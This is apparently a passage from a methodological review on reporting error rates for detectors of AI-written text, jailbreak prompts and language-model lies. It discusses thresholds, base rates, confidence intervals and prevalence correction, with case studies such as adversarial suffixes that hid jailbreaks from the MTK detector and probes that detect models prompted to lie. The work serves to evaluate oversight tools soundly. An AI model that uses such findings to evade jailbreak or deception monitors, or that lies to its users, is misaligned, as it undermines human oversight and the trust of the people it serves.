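In a later test, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*) ran two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on applications to an American master's program in public policy. For the essays from 2020 to 2022, ChatGPT was available for only one day before the last deadline, so nearly every flag on them is false. GPTZero's strictest label flagged between 0.1% and 0.3% of these essays each year, and Pangram's "AI" label flagged 0.1% or less. Isley and colleagues report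 no evidence of a higher FPR for international applicants or for people who submitted English test scores.

This is good evidence about these two products, with some reservations. Fewer than 1% of applicants had an essay flagged, so there were few false positives to compare between groups, and the test could have missed a modest gap. Applicants to a competitive program probably also write better English than most people who take the TOEFL. GPTZero gave the team free access, although the results for Pangram were similar.

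The low rates also depend on which labels count as flags and whether the rate is per essay or per applicant. When the team counted Pangram's "mixed" label as a flag, the FPR rose to between 1.4% and 2.8% of essays. Each applicant submitted at least five essays, so between 6.3% and 11.9% of applicants had at least one flagged. The rate per applicant is the relevant one for a university that treats a single flag as grounds for suspicion.

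In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) compared 135,389 documents by non-native writers with professionally edited versions of the same documents. This holds author and topic constant, which comparisons between groups of writers can't do. Across all years, editing raised the share flagged as AI from 24.9% to 29.5% for Fast-DetectGPT, but lowered it from 19.2% to 8.5% for another detector, MAGE.

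The headline result, that FPRs across 13 detectors ranged from 0% to 100%, is much less informative. Park and colleagues converted every detector's score to a scale from 0 to 1 and set the threshold at 0.5 for all of them. Nobody had calibrated that threshold on academic writing, so an FPR of 100% shows that 0.5 was the wrong threshold for that detector, which might still rank texts well. The *change* in FPR after editing also depends on the threshold, although Park and colleagues claim it doesn't. A detector that flags every text before and after editing will show no change in FPR, however much editing changes its scores.

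The paper also gives two different false-positive rates for MAGE on the unedited documents from 2018 to 2022, 16.7% and 21.9%, so the direction of its results is more trustworthy than their size. One of its authors works for the editing company that supplied the data, and that company has an interest in showing that detectors react to editing.

These findings can all be true because they concern different detectors, writers and thresholds. The 61% from 2023 is not an estimate of the false-alarm rate for a current commercial product, nor is the 0.1% from graduate admissions an estimate for 150-word homework answers.

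### A threshold for each group

If the FPR varies with length or writer, one response is to fit a separate threshold for each group. Janga and Zhan did this for every combination of six lengths and three detectors (the third uses the rank of each token among the model's predictions). Over 300 random splits of the data, the average FPR was between 4.9% and 5.1% for all 18 combinations. In any one split, the rate could be about 1.7 percentage points higher or lower.

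The groups of texts that share a threshold have to be narrow enough. When the team used one threshold for all lengths from 10 to 100 tokens, Binoculars had a false-alarm rate of 10.6% at 10 tokens and 1.4% at 100.

But each group needs its own calibration set, and small sets give erratic thresholds here too. With 100 human passages of 50 tokens and a 5% target, the log-likelihood detector's FPR ranged from 1.9% to 9.8%. At 1,000 passages per group, covering six lengths and three kinds of text would take 18,000 passages, and separating native from non-native writers would double that.

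Using a separate threshold for each group also requires knowing which group an item belongs to. Anyone can count a text's tokens, but the text isn't labeled with its author's first language. If a university asked students for their first language, they would have a reason to claim whichever group had the more lenient threshold.

Giving two groups the same false-positive rate can also give them different detection rates. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Human-written texts average 0 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, while machine-written texts average 2.5 in both. A 5% false-positive rate then requires a threshold of 1.645 for the first group and 2.145 for the second. At these thresholds, the detector catches 80% of the machine-written texts from the first group and 64% from the second.

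Using a threshold of 2.145 for everyone keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% in both groups and doesn't require knowing anyone's first language, but detection falls to 64% for both groups. That reduction seems acceptable when a false accusation could lead to someone losing a degree, though a company filtering spam might well prefer to catch more.

Choosing how old the human texts should be is harder. Texts from before ChatGPT are the safest source of human writing, but they become less representative as people's style and subjects change, and nobody can be sure that people wrote the newer ones.

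### Declining to answer

A separate threshold can hold the FPR at 5% even when the detector is useless. At 10 tokens, the log-likelihood detector flagged 4.8% of human passages and 3.7% of machine passages, slightly worse than flagging at random. Binoculars detected 10.5% of machine passages at this length and 59.1% at 200 tokens.

Janga and Zhan therefore let the detector abstain:

1. Choose the lowest TPR that would make a verdict worth having.
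2. For each length, estimate the TPR on a validation set of machine-written passages, using the threshold for that length.
3. If even the upper confidence limit of the estimate is below the minimum, answer "insufficient evidence" for every passage of that length.

The rule depends only on a passage's length, not its score, so abstaining doesn't affect the FPR of the remaining verdicts. A minimum word count like Turnitin's is a cruder version of the same idea.

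The drawback is that many texts get no verdict. With a minimum TPR of 80%, the rule allowed no verdicts from any detector at any length. With a minimum of 50%, it allowed them only from Binoculars at 200 tokens, and with 30%, from all three detectors at 200 tokens but none at shorter lengths. The team estimates from the spread of its scores that the log-likelihood detector would need about 1,100 tokens to reach 80%. This estimate extrapolates from passages of at most 200 tokens and assumes that the averages stop changing with length.

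The rule also depends on which machine-written passages are in the validation set. At 200 tokens, the log-likelihood detector caught 61.1% of passages by Llama-3.1 but only 11.5% of those by a Mistral model. If the validation set had contained only Llama passages, the detector would have passed the rule despite missing most of the Mistral passages. Abstentions also complicate every rate in a report, since someone has to decide whether an unanswered item counts as a miss.

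### Ranking and detection

Detection rates are often disappointing once the threshold gives the intended FPR. MTK, the jailbreak detector mentioned earlier, caught 11% of a set of suffix attacks called SAA on Llama-2 at a 5.4% FPR and 100% at a 7.6% FPR. Its AUROC on these attacks was 0.942. If attack and harmless scores had followed normal distributions with equal spread, that AUROC would have meant a TPR of about 72% at a 5% FPR, but the actual attack scores were bunched just below the threshold.

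The bunching might have come from the test data, because every SAA prompt in MTK's release makes the same underlying request. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built 850 SAA prompts with different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of them. When they removed the suffixes, MTK caught 93.5%, so the suffixes were hiding the attack.

Other detectors had similar gaps between AUROC and TPR. At a nominal 5% false-alarm rate, 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model had at least one large attack family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a TPR below 20%. At a nominal 1%, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks averaged over the twelve families, although average AUROCs were as high as 0.962.

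AUROC still has advantages. It lets researchers compare detectors before anyone has decided how much a false alarm matters, which will differ between a bank and a hobby forum. It is also more stable than the TPR at a strict threshold, which depends on the few highest-scoring harmless items.

AUROC can also show whether a detector failed because of its scores or its threshold, as it did for the lie detector described earlier. HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.090 for SAA on Llama-3, so it scored an attack above a harmless prompt only about 9% of the time, and no reasonable threshold would have worked.

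AUROC averages over every possible FPR, including rates that nobody would accept. Tehabsim and colleagues cite an argument by Carlini and colleagues (2022) that security research should report the TPR at low FPRs for this reason. In Tehabsim and colleagues' own results on Llama-2, MTK's average AUROC was 0.935 and the perplexity filter's was 0.574, barely better than chance. At a nominal FPR of 1%, however, the perplexity filter did better, catching 17.1% of attacks against MTK's 12.5%, with fewer false positives.

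Stated operating points are therefore better evidence of how a detector will perform in use, with AUROC as a supplement. One operating point isn't enough, because a small change in the FPR can greatly change the result, as it did for SAA. Reporting two or three, each with its realized FPR, would show how much the result depends on the FPR. A partial AUROC, which covers only the low-FPR part of the curve, is a compromise, but users still can't learn from it how many attacks they would catch.

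Operating points can also mislead if they rest on few cases or if the true-positive and false-positive rates count different things. The deception detector in *AgentDecept* was tested on only 37 positive cases. It caught all of them at a 5% FPR but only seven (18.9%) at a 1% FPR, so the true TPR at 1% FPR could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to a third.

*AgentDecept* also measures TPR over whole tasks but FPR over single turns, and a task takes an average of 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a 1% FPR per turn would produce at least one false alarm in 15% of honest 16-turn tasks, and a 5% FPR would do so in 56%. A user who receives one verdict per task would find the detector far less precise than the table suggests.

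### Luck in the random seed

MTK's results also depend on a random seed, which determines the reference prompts, the sample of test attacks and a random component of the scoring. The released code sets one seed per model. Tehabsim and colleagues repeated the evaluation with about 50 seeds per model and ranked the seeds by average AUROC. The released seed ranked first for Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, and second for Llama-2.

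If someone had picked the four seeds blindly, the chance of all four landing in the top two would be about 1 in 390,000. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the seeds were chosen. Keeping the best of many runs during development would produce this pattern and inflate the results in the same way as choosing a threshold on the evaluation set.

Average AUROC varied fairly little between seeds, but detection rates for individual attack families varied widely. On Mistral, MTK caught every SAA attack with the released seed, but its median detection rate across seeds was 30.3%, with a range of 0% to 100%. The range was the same when the team kept the test prompts and scoring fixed and redrew only the reference prompts.

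To test the effect of the reference prompts, they replaced 200 of the 800 malicious ones with prompts shaped like SAA attacks and refitted the threshold to a 5% FPR. On Llama-3, SAA detection rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered SAA detection from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. Two teams using different reference prompts could therefore run the same detector at the same nominal FPR and reach opposite conclusions about whether it works. Reporting the median and range over many seeds would make this visible.

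The team used four models from 2023 or 2024 because MTK's release supports them. The exact rates probably don't carry over to current models, but using a newer model would not make a threshold fitted on Dolly suit real users. ToxicChat and WildChat only approximate the traffic of any particular service. The attacks were published prompts that nobody had adapted to these detectors, so the detection rates are likely to be higher than they would be against someone trying to evade detection.

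## What is each percentage a percentage of?

Every rate has a numerator (what the researchers counted), a denominator (what they counted it out of) and a unit (what they treated as one item). Changing any of these can affect the rate more than switching detectors would.

Estimates of how much of the web AI has written show how large the effect can be. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, and Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran the same detector, Open Pangram, on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026) covers another count, by the firm Graphite. Together they give four answers:

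| Source | AI share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | 10% | 10,000 random English pages from July 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 35% | The pages in that sample with a publication date after ChatGPT's release |
| Graphite | About 50% | Newly published English articles of at least 100 words |
| Visokay and colleagues | 24% | Pages in any language with at least 500 characters of main text, August 2026 |

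The 35% is a share of at most about 1,500 of the 10,000 pages, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, according to the Pew Research Center, which published Bestvater and colleagues' study. Pew also warns that dated pages aren't a random subset of the web. The headline of Slashdot's *One-Third of Web Pages are Now Written With AI, Says Pew Research* (2026) omits both the 35%'s restriction to dated pages and the 10% figure for all pages.

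Graphite's share has been flat since about January 2025, while Visokay and colleagues' has been rising faster than before, by 8.1 percentage points a year. These results are compatible because Graphite counts new articles and Visokay and colleagues count everything in the archive. If half of all new pages come from AI, the share among all pages will keep rising for years as new pages outnumber old ones. (This explains a rise, though not why it sped up.)

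Different denominators don't fully explain the gap between Pew's result and that of Visokay and colleagues, who estimate that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of pages on a denominator like Pew's. They describe this range as bracketing Pew's 10%, but 10% lies below it. The remaining gap must have another cause, perhaps the two teams' different thresholds.

### Words, documents and people

A percentage can be of tokens, passages, documents, conversations or people, and a rate for one usually can't be converted into a rate for another. Isley and colleagues found that 56% of applicants in 2025 submitted at least one essay that GPTZero flagged as AI-written. Each applicant wrote five essays, so the share of essays flagged could be anywhere from 11%, if each flagged applicant had one flagged essay, to 56%, if all five were flagged.

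A document rate also doesn't show how much of each document AI wrote. Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on 258 texts that people had written with a language model, which produced a median of 77% of the tokens. Open Pangram flagged 94% of these texts and Binoculars flagged 34%. Binoculars flagged fewer than half of the texts that were more than three-quarters AI-generated. Open Pangram flagged at least a quarter of those that were less than a quarter AI-generated. Whether these flags are false alarms depends on how much AI text a document needs to count as positive, so a report has to state that threshold for readers to interpret the 94%.

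A report can also mix two units. *AgentDecept*, for example, counted detections per task but false alarms per turn. Interpretability claims need a denominator too. "Twelve features respond to deception" means little unless the report also gives the number of features searched.

### Items that never get a score

Some items drop out between collection and scoring. Suppose a jailbreak detector works by asking a language model whether a prompt is an attack and reading its answer. The model may refuse to discuss the prompt, the program may crash, or the answer may be something like "it depends", which the program can't parse. An invented test might go like this:

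| | Attacks | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 500 | 500 |
| Removed as duplicates | 20 | 10 |
| Sent to the detector | 480 | 490 |
| Model refused to answer | 60 | 2 |
| Program crashed | 10 | 8 |
| Answer could not be parsed | 10 | 5 |
| Scored | 400 | 475 |
| Flagged | 340 | 19 |

Dividing flagged prompts by scored prompts gives a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 4.0%. But a real service has to do something with the prompts that got no answer:

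- If it lets them through, the TPR is 340 / 480, or 71%, and the FPR is 19 / 490, or 3.9%.
- If it blocks them, the TPR is 420 / 480, or 87.5%, and the FPR is 34 / 490, or 6.9%.

Neither service performs as the report claims, because dropping items is valid only if the detector would have done as well on them as on the rest. That seems unlikely here, since the model refused to answer for one attack in eight but for almost no harmless prompts. A refusal may even be a useful warning sign. Counting refusals, but no other dropped items, as flags gives a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 4.3%, which looks like the best policy.

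Readers can work all this out from a flow of counts like the one in the table. The counts for positive and negative items should be in separate columns, because a single total of 95 unanswered prompts would hide that 80 of them were attacks.

Abstentions need the same treatment: the report should give the share of texts that received a verdict next to the error rates.

Filters that researchers apply before the test can matter even more. Common Crawl captured 194.9 billion pages across 71 crawls, and 112.7 billion of them (58%) had the 500 characters of text that Visokay and colleagues required. They sampled 5,118,347 of these and scored them all with Open Pangram. The filter is reasonable, since detectors do badly on very short texts. But if none of the excluded pages contained AI text, the 24% would be only about 14% of all captures.

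### Pooled and averaged rates

Suppose a detector catches 900 of 1,000 attacks in one family and 10 of 100 in another. Pooling the counts gives 910 / 1,100, or 82.7%. Averaging the two families' rates gives (90% + 10%) / 2, or 50%.

Both calculations are correct, but they weight the attack families differently. Pooling weights each family by its number of test items, which often reflects only how easy those items were to collect. If the team had collected 1,000 attacks from each family, the pooled rate would also have been 50%. Averaging by family gives a rare family of attacks as much weight as a common one. That makes sense if attackers can switch to whatever works, but not if the aim is to predict how many of today's attacks a service will catch.

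For that aim, the weights should come from the traffic itself:

Overall TPR = Σ (share of real attacks in family f × TPR in family f)

If the harder family makes up 5% of real attacks, the weighted result is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 10% = 86%. Visokay and colleagues did this for web pages. They oversampled pages from the best-connected websites, then weighted each kind of page by how common it was in the archive.

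False-positive rates have the same problem. On pages from before 2022, when almost nothing on the web came from a language model, Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of 1.34 million English-only pages and 28.5% of about 433,000 pages that mixed English with another language. The pooled rate is 10.4%, more than double the rate for the English-only pages and just over a third of the rate for the mixed-language pages. Reporting the rate and count for each group solves this, because readers can then weight the groups as they choose.

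### Small samples

A percentage without counts also hides how uncertain it is. A detector that catches 18 of 20 attacks has a measured TPR of 90%. The textbook 95% confidence interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

Here p̂ is the measured rate and n is the number of items. For 18 out of 20, the formula gives a range of 77% to 103%, but a rate can't exceed 100%. The formula assumes that the estimate follows a normal distribution, and this assumption fails when n is small or the rate is close to 0% or 100%.

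The Wilson interval works much better. It collects all the true rates that would make the observed result unsurprising, and with z = 1.96 its limits are:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 18 out of 20, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 70% to 97%. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and is a little wider, at 68% to 99%. Either is fine as long as the report names it.

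The choice of formula matters most when the count is zero. If a detector flags none of 300 harmless prompts, the textbook formula gives an FPR of 0% with a margin of error of zero. The same calculation that gave the minimum of 299 negative items earlier gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/300) at 95% confidence, so the true FPR could still be about 1%.

The limit is approximately 3 / n, since −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. It is one-sided, meaning the whole 5% chance of error is on one side. The upper end of a two-sided Wilson interval for the same data is slightly higher, at 1.3%.

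A large study can report percentages based on small subsamples. Bestvater and colleagues analyzed 490,000 pages, but their figure for .gov websites in 2026 is 0.76% of 669 pages, or about five pages, with a Wilson interval of roughly 0.3% to 1.7%. In the second half of 2025 the figure was 1.4% of 509 pages, or about seven, so the apparent fall reflects a difference of about two pages. Readers can see this because the table gives the number of pages behind each percentage.

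### Repeated runs of one prompt

All these formulas assume independent items. Counting repeated runs of the same prompt as separate items violates that assumption. Researchers run each prompt several times because language models often give different answers to the same prompt.

Suppose the 300 harmless trials were really 30 prompts with ten runs each. If a prompt's ten runs always agree, the team has tested 30 items, and the upper limit on the FPR is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5% instead of 1%. If the runs agree only partly, the truth is in between. For n prompts with m runs each, and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same prompt, the effective number of items is roughly:

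nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between trials on the same prompt is ρ = 0.5, the 300 trials provide about as much information as 55 independent trials. When there are no false positives, ρ can't be estimated from the data, so it is safer to count prompts rather than trials.

A statistical model can account for repeated prompts by giving each prompt its own baseline. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses a "random intercept" for every prompt because the study ran the same prompts repeatedly under different conditions. The model can then separate the effect of a condition from differences in prompt difficulty.

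Items can also be related without being repeats. Visokay and colleagues found that false positives cluster within websites, probably because the detector reacts to a site's template. Their model has no term for individual websites because adding one for each of the 505,974 sites would have required too much computation. Their 95% interval for the overall share, 22.9% to 24.4%, is therefore probably too narrow, although the median site contributed only six pages.

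### What NIST AI 800-3 distinguishes

Whether more runs help depends on what the rate is supposed to describe. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report on this, NIST AI 800-3. The report, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes two quantities:

- Benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular questions in a benchmark.
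- Generalized accuracy is performance on the whole population of similar questions that the benchmark might have included.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and a model always answers the same 50 correctly and the other 50 incorrectly. Its benchmark accuracy is 50% with no uncertainty, because running the questions again would give the same result. Its generalized accuracy is also about 50%, but with an interval from 40% to 60%, because a different set of 100 questions could well have been easier or harder.

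In general, let pᵢ be the chance of a correct answer to question i, and suppose each of n questions gets K runs. The variances of the two estimates are:

- Benchmark: (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / nK
- Generalized: (variance of pᵢ between questions) / n + (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / nK

More runs shrink the terms with K in them, but only more questions shrink the variance between questions.

Keller and colleagues analyzed 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, compares three ways of computing the intervals on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The simplest divides the standard deviation of the results by √n. This gives intervals that are much too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it treats differences between questions as uncertainty. The intervals are valid for generalized accuracy, but averaging several runs per question makes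 them narrower.

A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) narrows the intervals further but hardly changes the point estimates. It assumes that the log-odds of a correct answer depend on the model's ability and the question's difficulty, and that difficulties follow a particular distribution. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so one model can beat another on a benchmark without being shown to do better on questions outside it.

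A GLMM also shows where the variation comes from. The tested models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about data tables and one about logical fallacies. Their scores on the table questions varied less between runs but more between questions than their scores on the fallacy questions. Adding questions would therefore make the table estimate more precise, while extra runs would help more on the fallacy questions.

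NIST's examples are question-answering tests, but the distinction applies equally to detectors. "The detector caught 90% of the attacks in this collection" is a benchmark claim, and "the detector catches 90% of such attacks" is a generalized claim. Most readers want the generalized claim, which has the wider uncertainty interval.

The narrower intervals from a GLMM are useful only if its assumptions are roughly right, and NIST recommends checking them. Few benchmarks are random samples of any population, which is a harder problem. If one team wrote all the attack prompts, readers can't calculate how well the detector would do on another team's prompts.

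### How many flags are correct

A detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% sounds like one whose flags are nearly always right. Whether they are depends on the base rate. Out of 10,000 texts, it would produce:

| Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 50 | 98.9% |
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 90.9% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8.3% |

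With a base rate of 1%, more than half of the flags are wrong. There are 99 texts without the property for every text with it, so even a small error rate among them produces as many flags as the detector's successes. With π for the base rate, the share of correct flags, also called precision or positive predictive value, is:

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Test sets often have equal numbers of positive and negative items. Precision measured on such a set (98.9% here) can be far higher than precision in a population where positives are rare, so a report should give the TPR and FPR and calculate precision only for stated base rates.

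Open Pangram flagged about 0.5% of university (.edu) pages in Bestvater and colleagues' samples from 2021 and 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT, and 1.0% in 2026. If the false-positive rate on these pages hasn't changed, about half of its 2026 flags on .edu pages were false alarms. On .com pages, the flagged share rose from 1.1% to 9.4%, so under the same assumption only about one flag in nine would be a false alarm.

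Rare positives also inflate percent agreement. As a check, Pew ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial detector, which agreed with Open Pangram on 96% of them. But both detectors label most pages human, so they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These two figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 90% of pages.

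### From flags to prevalence

Sometimes nobody needs to know which texts AI wrote, only how many. The share of flagged items is a poor estimate of this, because it includes false positives and leaves out missed items. If the TPR and FPR are known, the correction is simple. Call the flagged share q:

1. Positive items contribute π × TPR to the flagged share.
2. Negative items contribute (1 − π) × FPR.
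3. So q = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR = FPR + π × (TPR − FPR).
4. Solving for π gives π = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The Rogan–Gladen correction estimates prevalence from the share of items a detector flags, given its TPR and FPR. If a detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 2% flags 12% of items, the estimated prevalence is (0.12 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or 12.8%. At that prevalence, 10,000 items would include 1,282 positives, of which the detector flags 1,026, and 8,718 negatives, of which it flags 174, for a total of 1,200 flagged items, or 12%.

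The corrected figure is close to the raw one only because false positives and false negatives nearly cancel. For this detector, they cancel exactly when the prevalence is 9.1%. The raw share is too high below that prevalence and too low above it. It also always understates growth, because each additional percentage point of AI text raises the raw share by only 0.78 points.

The formula is easy to apply, but it can fail in several ways:

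- **The FPR is wrong for this population.** At an FPR of 4.5%, the same 12% of flags would mean a prevalence of 9.9%. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's English threshold for a 1% FPR on benchmark texts, and 4.5% is what they found on English-only web pages.
- **The TPR is wrong.** At a TPR of 60%, the estimate would be 17.2%. Open Pangram caught 90% of fully AI-generated English text when the test data included collections related to its training set, but 72.5% without them. Visokay and colleagues calculate that using the higher figure would have understated prevalence by about 20%.
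- **The detector is barely better than chance.** The denominator is then close to zero, and tiny errors produce huge swings. On web pages, Visokay and colleagues' model put the gap between Binoculars' TPR and FPR before 2022 at between −6 and 4 percentage points.
- **The flagged share is below the FPR.** The estimate is then negative. People usually replace it with zero, which is sensible for one estimate but biases an average of many.

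The TPR and FPR are estimated from samples, so they have sampling error even when they are right on average. If the 2% FPR came from 10 flags among 500 human texts, its Wilson interval is 1.1% to 3.6%. Across that interval, the change in FPR alone lowers the estimated prevalence from 13.8% to 11.0%. No correction can identify which flagged items are false positives.

### How published estimates handle these errors

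Visokay and colleagues compare their study with seven earlier projects. These are Pew's, Graphite's, and those by Dolezal and colleagues (2026) on newly archived web pages, Brooks and colleagues (2024) on Wikipedia, Russo and colleagues (2025) on peer reviews, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) on preprints, and Liang and colleagues (2024 and 2025) on scientific writing.

| Study | Corrects for false positives? | Corrects for missed items? | Uncertainty |
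|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | No | No | None reported |
| Dolezal and colleagues | No | No | None reported |
| Graphite | Yes | No | None reported |
| Brooks and colleagues | Threshold set for a 1% FPR, nothing subtracted | No | Lower bound |
| Russo and colleagues | Subtracts an estimated FPR | No | Resampling, lower bound |
| Elazar and Antoniak | Yes | Yes, by Rogan–Gladen | 95% confidence interval |
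| Liang and colleagues | Within the method | Within the method | From validation tests |
| Visokay and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Covers sampling and detector error |

Correcting only for false positives gives a figure that is probably too low, which is fine if the report calls it a lower bound, as Brooks and Russo and their colleagues do. Without any correction, readers can't tell whether the figure is too high or too low. Pew acknowledges that the 1% of pre-ChatGPT pages its detector flagged were probably human-written. If the detector still wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages and misses a quarter of AI text, correcting for both would raise Pew's 10% to about 12%.

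Pew also notes that its 35% for dated pages matches Dolezal and colleagues' 35% for newly published websites. The match is weaker support than it looks, because both teams used Pangram detectors and neither corrected for errors, so both figures could be off in the same direction.

Visokay and colleagues treat every flag on pages from before 2022 as a probable false positive and use those pages to estimate the false positive rate for each kind of page. They estimate the true positive rate from labeled benchmarks. A Bayesian model then estimates prevalence and both rates together, so that uncertainty about the detectors widens the final interval for prevalence.

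The correction seems to leave some false positives in. The model estimates that between 0.8% and 4.9% of pages in 2019 contained AI text, depending on how well connected the website was. Hardly any text generators were in use then, and Pangram's newest commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from 2019 to 2021.

The pre-2022 pages can't show how the detectors behave today. If flags increase after 2022, either AI text has become more common or the detector has begun to flag more human text, and the flags alone can't show which. The team assumes that the error rates shifted once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. Fifteen versions of the model that share this assumption and let prevalence vary over time put the AI share in August 2026 between 22.3% and 24.2%. A version with no shift gave 27.7% but fitted the data much worse. When the team let the false-positive rate drift gradually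 in a pilot, the estimate at the end of the series ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed, and the team could not determine from the data which version was right.

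## Which model, conditions and labels does a figure belong to?

A detection rate describes one version of a detector, run on the output of particular models under particular settings and scored against one set of labels. If a report leaves any of these out, readers can't tell whether the figure applies to their own case. An invented sentence shows how much can be missing:

> Our probe detects lies in large language models with 91% balanced accuracy.

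A complete version, also invented, might read:

> We tested version 1.2 of our probe on replies by Heron-30B-Chat (weights revision 7c41e0, 8-bit precision). The model ran at temperature 0.7 with reasoning off, no tools, a limit of 1,000 tokens and the system prompt in Appendix B. The questions came from version 2.1 of TownFacts. We labelled a reply a lie if it contradicted the answer that the model gave to at least nine of ten neutral phrasings of the question. Otter-2 (release of May 3, 2026), with the prompt in Appendix C, compared the answers. We set the threshold to flag 1% of 2,000 separate honest replies. The probe then flagged 516 of 600 lies (86%) and 24 of 600 honest replies (4%), a balanced accuracy of 91%.

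Readers can now see that the figure doesn't cover Heron with reasoning on. They can also see that "lie" here means a reply that contradicts the model's usual answer, which is a weaker standard than an intention to deceive.

### What to state with a figure

| Condition | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model and checkpoint | One name can cover several releases, and vendors sometimes update the model behind a name |
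| Numerical precision | Storing weights in fewer bits changes the activations that a probe reads |
| System prompt | These standing instructions change what a model writes and what it seems to believe |
| Sampling settings | Temperature (how random the choice of each token is) and length limits change the text that the detector sees |
| Reasoning on or off | A judge that reads a model's reasoning has much less to go on without it |
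| Tools | A model with a search engine or a code interpreter produces different output |
| Detector version | Vendors retrain and retire their products |
| Judge version, prompt and cut-off | Each can change which outputs count as lies or successes |
| Dataset version | Curators correct answers and reword prompts without changing the dataset's name |
| Source of labels | Error rates compare verdicts with labels, so wrong labels give wrong rates |

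Nakajima and Mizuno come close to this standard in their study of rewritten abstracts. "GPT-4o" alone could mean any of three models in their list, so they give the full API name of each release. For models with public weights, they give the repository and revision hash. They ran 15 of the 23 versions at temperature 1.0 with a limit of 2,048 tokens. For the other eight, from the GPT-5 series, they used the provider's defaults and a higher limit of 4,096 tokens, because these models spend some of their tokens on internal reasoning. Reporting "provider's defaults" is less precise than reporting a number, since a provider can change its defaults.

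Nakajima and Mizuno also disclose how they prepared the text. Language models tend to write curved quotation marks and long dashes, while the published abstracts had plain ones, so a detector could learn to recognize the punctuation instead of the prose. To prevent this, they converted all the text for their own detectors to plain characters, which changed 46% of the rewrites. They sent the commercial detector Pangram the unconverted text, so any difference in results between Pangram and their detectors could partly reflect the difference in input.

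### The same detectors on 32 models

Cooney and colleagues measured how much the choice of model matters for lie detection. They tested four detectors:

- The Apollo probe is the activation-based lie detector described earlier.
- Did-You-Lie (DYL) asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activations at its yes-or-no answer.
- Unrelated Questions asks the model 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with its reply, then classifies the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no".
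- The chain-of-thought judge is a separate model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the reply and any reasoning that the model wrote before it. It grades its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10, and a grade of 8 or more counts as a lie.

They trained the first three detectors separately for each model. The test used trivia questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. For each question, they collected one reply under a system prompt that encouraged honesty and one under a system prompt that encouraged lying, for about 5,000 replies in total. These are the balanced accuracies for six of the models:

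| Model | Apollo | DYL | Unrelated Questions | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.53 |

Across all 32 models, the Apollo probe ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. Someone who tested it on only one model could have called it excellent after choosing Gemma 4 31B or dismissed it after choosing Qwen3 4B. The ranking of detectors also changes from model to model. DYL is far behind Apollo on Gemma 4 31B, level with it on Qwen 3.5 27B and ahead of it on Qwen 3.6 27B.

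Detectors were generally more accurate on more capable models. Across the 31 models scored on a public capability index, the rank correlation between score and balanced accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, depending on the detector. But accuracy can differ between models with the same score. The Apollo probe's accuracy ranged from 0.85 to 0.95 on four models that scored 42. The probe's accuracy also fell by 0.11 from Qwen 3.5 27B to its successor of the same size. Chance would produce a much smaller drop in 5,000 independent replies, but these replies share 128 system prompts, so they aren't fully independent.

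The judge's results depend mostly on whether there is reasoning to read. It scored at least 0.85 on 27 of the 32 models but only 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which don't write out their reasoning before they answer. The team couldn't train Unrelated Questions on models whose reasoning they couldn't turn off, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss models, so its results cover fewer models.

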